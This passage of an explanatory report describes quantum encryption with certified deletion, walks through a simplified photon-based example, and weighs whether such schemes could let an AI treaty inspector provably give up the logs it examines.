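The argument about the two machines does not apply to quantum data, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this to let the holder of an encrypted message prove that they have given up any chance of reading the message. They compare it to returning a locked safe without ever having had the key. The person who returned it cannot get at the contents, even if the key later becomes public.

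Bartusek and Khurana give a simplified version, which is easiest to picture with particles of light. A photon can carry a bit in a "straight" or a "diagonal" setting. Measuring it in the wrong setting gives a random result and destroys the original bit. The sender chooses the settings at random and keeps them secret:

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's setting | Straight | Diagonal | Straight | Diagonal |
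| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result if the holder measures diagonally | Random | 0 | Random | 1 |

The sender hides a one-bit message by flipping it if the straight bits contain an odd number of 1s. To delete the message, the holder measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. This destroys the straight bits, and the sender checks that the results for photons 2 and 4 are correct. A holder who measured every photon in the straight setting instead would keep the message but have to guess those two results, with a one-in-four chance of getting both right. With 100 photons to guess, the chance is about one in 10³⁰.

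Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only simple quantum devices and tolerates some noise. But the holder must not receive the key until after the deletion, which rules the scheme out for an AI inspector. A holder with both the key and the encrypted message could read the message without disturbing the photons, then produce a valid certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same weakness in public-key versions. An inspector has to read the logs to judge them, and its context, notes and key-value cache are then ordinary data that anyone with access can copy.

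Bartusek and Khurana describe a way round this, in which a quantum server computes on encrypted data without reading it, reverses the computation and then certifies that it has deleted the data. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) develops a similar method. Bartusek and Khurana's guarantee holds only if the server behaves honestly during the computation, which a treaty could not assume. The server would also have to run the whole language model as a quantum computation, which is far beyond any existing machine.

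Researchers are still improving the basic tools in 2026. If each bit of the message needed 256 photons, the inspector's tokens alone would take about 570 million photons. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) aims to use photons more efficiently. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets the sender upload the data through ordinary, non-quantum messages. The recipient can keep those messages forever, so this scheme is unlikely to protect a secret against unlimited future computing power.

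Certified deletion looks better suited to records that nobody has opened. For instance, if the encrypted report in Rowstron's design were in quantum form, the inspecting party could prove after the dispute period that it had given up the report unread. The party would need a quantum memory that could preserve the report for weeks or months.
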